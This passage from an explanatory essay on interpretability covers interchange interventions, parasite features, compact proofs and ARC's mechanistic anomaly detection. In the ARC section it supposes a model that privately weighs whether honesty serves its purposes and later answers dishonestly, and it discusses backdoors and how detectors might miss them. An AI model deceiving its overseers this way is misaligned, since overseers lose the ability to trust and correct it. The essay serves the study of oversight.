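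Preferring the simplest explanation did not narrow the candidates to one in these experiments, and Méloux and colleagues doubt that we should reject an explanation because it involves one more neuron than its rival. They also consider accepting any explanation that lets us predict and control the network. This may be enough for an engineer correcting a fault, but it is less satisfactory for an auditor who has to report whether a model considered someone's age, because two explanations could support equally good predictions and give opposite answers.

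### Maps that do the work themselves

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that the trick in the parity example is available very widely. If researchers may use any reversible alignment map, then any algorithm for a task fits any network that performs the task, provided the swapped values all come from runs on real inputs. The proof rests on five assumptions:

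- It is possible to list the inputs one by one, as it is for texts.
- Different inputs produce different activations in every layer.
- Every layer has some activation that would lead to each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's steps.
- The network performs the task correctly.

The result depends mainly on the second and third assumptions. If every input leaves a distinct activation, a sufficiently complicated map can recover the input from the activation, calculate any step of any algorithm, and return an activation that leads to the output the algorithm predicts. The unused unit h₂ makes this possible in the parity network. Without it, the inputs 0, 0, 0 and 1, 1, 0 would produce the same activations, and no map could make account B fit.

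The theorem guarantees only that a map exists, so the researchers also tried to find such maps by training them. In one task, a language model reads "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" and has to continue with "Juana". The candidate algorithm first records the order in which the names appear, then uses that record to choose a name. Using non-linear maps, the researchers reached an IIA of essentially 100% on Pythia language models with random weights. These models couldn't do the task, so the experiment succeeded even where the theorem's last assumption fails. Since a random network can pass this test, passing it is not evidence of what a trained network has learned.

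The choice of map also affected what the researchers appeared to find in a trained network. On a task comparing two pairs of objects, the algorithm fitted well in early layers and poorly in the third when the maps were rotations, a restricted kind of linear map. This seemed to show where in the network the computation happens. With non-linear maps, however, the algorithm fitted almost perfectly in all the layers.

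Two results make this problem less severe. When the researchers trained the maps on sentences with some names and tested them on sentences with others, the IIA was low, so the maps had partly memorised their training examples. In the comparison task, one algorithm never scored much above 50% with any map the researchers tried. They attribute this to the maps' limited capacity, but it shows that researchers may not find every false explanation the theorem allows.

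### Restricting the map

The most common reply is to allow only simple maps. A rotation can't calculate x₂ ⊕ x₃ from x₂ and x₃, so allowing only rotations would have ruled out the map that rescued account B. On the mango task, linear maps also followed the model's progress. They fitted the algorithm nearly perfectly only once training was complete, while a large non-linear map did so from the start.

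This restriction assumes that networks store information linearly. There is some reason to expect this, since later layers can easily use information in that form. But Geiger and colleagues cite small recurrent networks that store sequences of symbols non-linearly. In 2025, they knew of no pretrained large language model that stored the value of a step this way. Non-linear maps could find such a value, which linear maps would miss, but they could also lead researchers to find many things that aren't in the model. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to balance these risks, and advise researchers to use linear maps where they have reason to believe that the information is stored linearly.

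An even stricter test would drop the map and require each step of the algorithm to have its own group of neurons, a standard known as constructive abstraction. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that a network and an algorithm can agree under every corresponding intervention without this showing where the network represents each step. Constructive abstraction would address that gap, but trained networks often fail it even when the explanation seems right. In a network that compares pairs of objects, Geiger and other colleagues found no separate neurons for the two comparisons, but they did find the expected algorithm after rotating the activations.

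Geiger and colleagues reply differently. They point out that the problem is older than neural networks: the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued in 1988 and 1992 that claims about which computation a system performs become trivial if the rules for matching physical states to computational ones are loose enough. Geiger and colleagues are willing to accept that a network implements every algorithm that some map can fit to it, because the map lets us control the network as the algorithm predicts. But they argue that not every such fact is explanatory. A good explanation should also predict what the network will do with unfamiliar inputs or after further training.

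Suppose we think a child tells whether two shapes or two faces match by judging whether they are the same. We would then expect her to do the same with arrows. Similarly, a model may be able to judge whether a price lies between two numbers. Geiger and colleagues cite work by Huang and colleagues in which locating such a step with linear maps helped predict how models would handle variations of a task, such as a price in Turkish lira. The disjoint-names experiment also tests whether an explanation extends to new cases, and the complicated maps failed that test.

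This is a sensible standard, and in practice it stops the sceptic's regress by testing the interpretation on outputs that weren't used to choose it. It still can't distinguish accounts A and B, which agree on every possible input, so we had to disable part of the network to tell them apart.

### When a linear map also misleads

Restricting the map offers less protection than it seemed to. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) used a linear map to make Pythia-1B, a small language model, appear to choose between singular and plural verbs according to gender. Under this rule, it would write "the man is" but "the woman are". The model does not follow the rule, yet swapping the supposed gender value between sentences pushed it towards the verb that the rule predicts.

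The map did this by connecting two directions in activation space that should be unrelated in the model. Activations for sentences about men differ from those for sentences about women along the first direction, and moving an activation along the second makes a plural verb more likely. The map used the difference along the first direction to set how far activations moved along the second. The researchers call the result a parasite feature, and prove that a linear map can produce one whenever two such directions exist and the activations are well enough separated. Under stricter assumptions, a rotation can also produce one.

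The same thing happened with an explanation that, unlike the rule about gender, researchers had taken seriously. To add 27 and 64, people carry a one from the ones column to the tens. If Llama-3.1-8B keeps a record of whether to carry, then replacing that record with the one from 18 + 11, which needs no carry, should change its answer from 91 to 81. Rotations had failed to find such a record, but a slightly more flexible linear map found a pair of directions that produced the expected changes.

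The researchers then removed those two directions from the model's activations. Its accuracy at addition was 98.8%, compared with 99.1% both normally and after removing two random directions. So the model hardly needed the supposed record to add. This is strong evidence rather than proof, because models sometimes compensate for a missing part. The researchers could also use the same difference between sums with and without a carry to change answers by amounts other than ten, which a real record of the carried one should not allow.

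They also found a way to recognise parasites by their geometry. When the model matches a verb to a plural subject, sentences with plural subjects lie in the region of activation space that leads to plural verbs, even before any intervention. In the gender example, sentences about men and women all lay in the region for singular verbs, and only the intervention moved any of them out. Researchers can therefore reject some false interpretations that pass the IIA test, but an interpretation that passes every such check may still be false.

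### Proofs that can't overstate a model's performance

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, avoid the problem of wrong interpretations in another way. They use an explanation to construct a proof that a model's average score over a specified set of inputs is at least b:

average score over all the inputs ≥ b

The proof consists of a program that calculates b from the model's weights and a mathematical argument that, whatever the weights are, the program never returns a number above the true average. A wrong explanation may therefore make b too low to be useful, but it can't make the inequality false, so the sceptic's third premise doesn't apply.

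Gross and colleagues tested the idea on 151 very small transformers, each with one layer and one attention head. Each model receives four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and has to output the largest. There are 64⁴ = 16,777,216 possible inputs, few enough to test each model on all of them. Doing so shows that the models are right 99.92% of the time on average, and it requires no understanding of how they work. But every extra number in the input multiplies the work by at least 64, and with ten numbers there would be about 10¹⁸ inputs.

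To find a shorter proof, the researchers examined how the models do the task. The attention head gives a number about 3.4 times as much attention as the next number down, so most of its attention goes to the largest. It then copies whatever it attends to into the output. The order of the numbers makes almost no difference.

This knowledge makes most of the cases redundant. The proof can consider sequences with at most three different numbers, namely the largest, the last one in the sequence and one other, and use them to derive a bound for all the rest. The work then grows with 64³ instead of 64⁴ or more. Using further details of how the model works shortens the proof again:

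| Proof | Approximate number of operations | Accuracy proved, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Analyse the model's main parts separately | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also use details of how those parts work | 2 million | 70.2% |

The models are equally accurate in all three rows. The proved bound falls because the explanation leaves out small irregularities in the weights, and the proof has to assume that these reduce accuracy as much as possible. More faithful explanations leave out less, and among proofs of similar length, those based on them gave higher bounds, so the bound can serve as a measure of an explanation's quality.

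The proof must also be short for a high bound to be evidence of understanding, because a proof that tries every input gives the best bound without explaining anything.

### What stops the proofs from scaling

The main obstacle is what Gross and colleagues call compounding structureless errors. Each part of a network contains some unexplained variation that looks like noise. A proof has to allow for the possibility that the noise from all the parts combines in the worst possible way.

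Suppose the correct answer leads its nearest rival by 5 points, and unexplained noise in each component can shift that lead by up to 1 point either way. With three components, the lead is at least 2, so the proof succeeds. With ten, the noise could shift the lead by 10, so the proof fails. If the shifts were independent, they would mostly cancel and typically add up to only about 3 points (√10 ≈ 3.2), so the model would usually be right. But the proof can't rely on this cancellation without establishing that it happens. A large language model has thousands of components whose noise might add up.

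Proofs of this kind also need a formal definition of success. That is easy to write for the task of finding the largest of four numbers, but nobody has one for "the model did not intend to deceive the user". A compact proof therefore could not check an NLA's claim about intentions even if the network were small.

*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) treats compact proofs as a general method for judging explanations that researchers have obtained by other means, and cites further work on these proofs by Wu and colleagues (2024) and Jaburi and colleagues (2025). On this view, researchers could convert such an explanation into a proof, then see how high a bound it supports and how little computation the proof takes to check. The method could then test more explanations, but researchers would still have to make the noise manageable and define success formally.

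### Explanations that allow for error

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) introduced the problem of latent knowledge with a thought experiment about a diamond in a vault. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* accepts that we can't expect to prove why a complex network behaves as it does, and proposes looking for heuristic explanations instead. These explanations assume that quantities are independent unless there is a reason to think otherwise, and they can be revised.

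In the example with ten noisy components, a heuristic explanation would start from the presumption that the shifts are unrelated. Their estimated combined effect would then be about 3 points, so the correct answer would usually be expected to win. If someone then showed that several components tend to push the same way, the estimate would change. This approach avoids the excessive pessimism of the proofs, but its conclusion may be wrong.

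ARC wants to use such explanations to notice when a model reaches a familiar output by an unfamiliar route. This is mechanistic anomaly detection. We begin with a set of inputs on which we trust the model's behaviour, and find an explanation of that behaviour in terms of the weights. For a new input x*, we then take the difference

f(x*) − average of f over the trusted inputs,

where f is some property of the output, and ask how much of it the explanation accounts for. In the vault, footage of an undisturbed diamond normally depends on the predictor's representation of a diamond that stays where it is. If a thief puts a screen in front of the camera, the same footage depends on something else.

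Ordinary anomaly detection flags unusual inputs. Mechanistic anomaly detection should instead flag inputs that the model handles in an unusual way, even if they look ordinary, and ignore unusual inputs that it handles in the usual way. ARC suggests testing this on backdoors, which are behaviours that someone has trained a model to show only in response to a trigger. It also suggests testing it on cases that arise naturally, such as a story in which a character gets a fact wrong. The model may have written the error because it doesn't know the fact, or because it expects the character not to know it. The text could be identical in both cases, so a method could only tell them apart by using the model's internal calculation.

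This proposal is an attractive response to the sceptic because we only need to know whether the mechanism is the same as before, without having to translate it into words. But we have to choose the trusted inputs correctly. If someone had already tampered with the camera in some of them, tampering would be part of the normal explanation.

### When the normal mechanism is the wrong one

Even with well-chosen inputs, the normal mechanism that the explanation describes may respond to something that merely coincided with the diamond's safety in every trusted case. Suppose the predictor represents "an object that reflects light like a diamond". If a thief swaps the diamond for a good imitation, the predictor produces the same footage through the same mechanism, and the detector reports nothing unusual.

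How damaging this is depends on what the predictor represents. If it doesn't distinguish the diamond from the imitation, it has no latent knowledge of the theft, and no method of reading it could have revealed the theft. If it does represent the swap, and predicts unchanged footage because the imitation looks the same, then the computation behind its prediction has changed, and a good detector should pick up the change.

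Detection is harder when the worrying mechanism was also active on the trusted inputs. For example, a model might consider before every answer whether honesty serves its purposes, and on the trusted inputs always conclude that it does. ARC hopes that a later dishonest answer would still stand out, because the trusted answers varied only with the model's beliefs, while its decision to be honest stayed fixed. But if the explanation of normal behaviour includes the step in which the model weighs up honesty, a detector might treat a different result of that step as normal.

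An overseer could tighten the test by flagging an input if any explanation sufficient for the trusted cases fails to cover it. An explanation that assumes the model is honest would be sufficient for the trusted answers but fail for the dishonest one. The stricter test would presumably also raise more false alarms. A plan to cure a disease that nobody has cured before can't work for the normal reason, because no normal reason exists, so an overseer who rejected every anomaly would reject the most useful plans along with the dangerous ones.

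Nobody can judge how well this would work without a precise definition of a heuristic explanation, and ARC did not yet have an adequate one after spending much of 2022 on the question. It still had to work out how to use such explanations to detect anomalies and how to find the explanations, and it thought there was a good chance that finding them would be impossible. The programme had not produced a standard auditing tool by 2026. When Anthropic's researchers searched for a hidden motive that year, and when others tested whether reading activations helps to predict the effect of an edit, they used NLAs, activation oracles, sparse autoencoders and similar tools. Results from cryptography suggest that, under standard assumptions, no efficient test can find every behaviour that someone might hide in a network.

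### Samples, causes and bounds

We can rank the checks from weakest to strongest by how much of a network's behaviour they cover, but covering more behaviour doesn't always reveal more about the network's internal steps.

| Check | What success establishes | Covers inputs nobody tried? | Tests the steps inside? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement on samples | The explanation fits the inputs tested | Only by statistical inference | No |
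| Interchange intervention | Changing this activation changes the output as predicted | Only by statistical inference | Yes, but a flexible map can pass falsely |
| Compact proof | Average performance is at least b | Yes, within the specified set | Indirectly, through the proof's length |

Agreement on samples can still be useful evidence. If an explanation correctly predicts the output for 1,000 inputs drawn at random, we can be 95% confident that it fails on fewer than 0.3% of inputs drawn in the same way (0.997¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). But the sample will probably miss a rare trigger. Correct predictions also don't show that the network uses what the explanation mentions. For example, RECAP's probes could read facts that the model hardly seemed to use.

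An interchange intervention shows that changing an activation changes the output. To conclude that the network ordinarily works as the explanation describes, a researcher also needs to show that the map from activations to the explanation's steps is too simple to do the calculation itself, that it succeeds on new inputs, and that removing the supposed step harms the network's performance. The explanation that Llama adds by carrying passed the intervention test but failed the removal test.

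Only a proof rules out surprises among the inputs it covers, and even a proof that a model is at least 99% accurate bounds only its average accuracy. The model could still be wrong on up to 1% of those inputs, and an adversary could choose them. Heuristic explanations would estimate average accuracy over the same inputs without guaranteeing it.

In the Saturn example, neither deleting the hint nor patching the activation that carries it shows how the model will treat the next hint. Proving a bound on how often the model follows hints would require a formal definition of a hint and a proof method that works on a network of the model's size.
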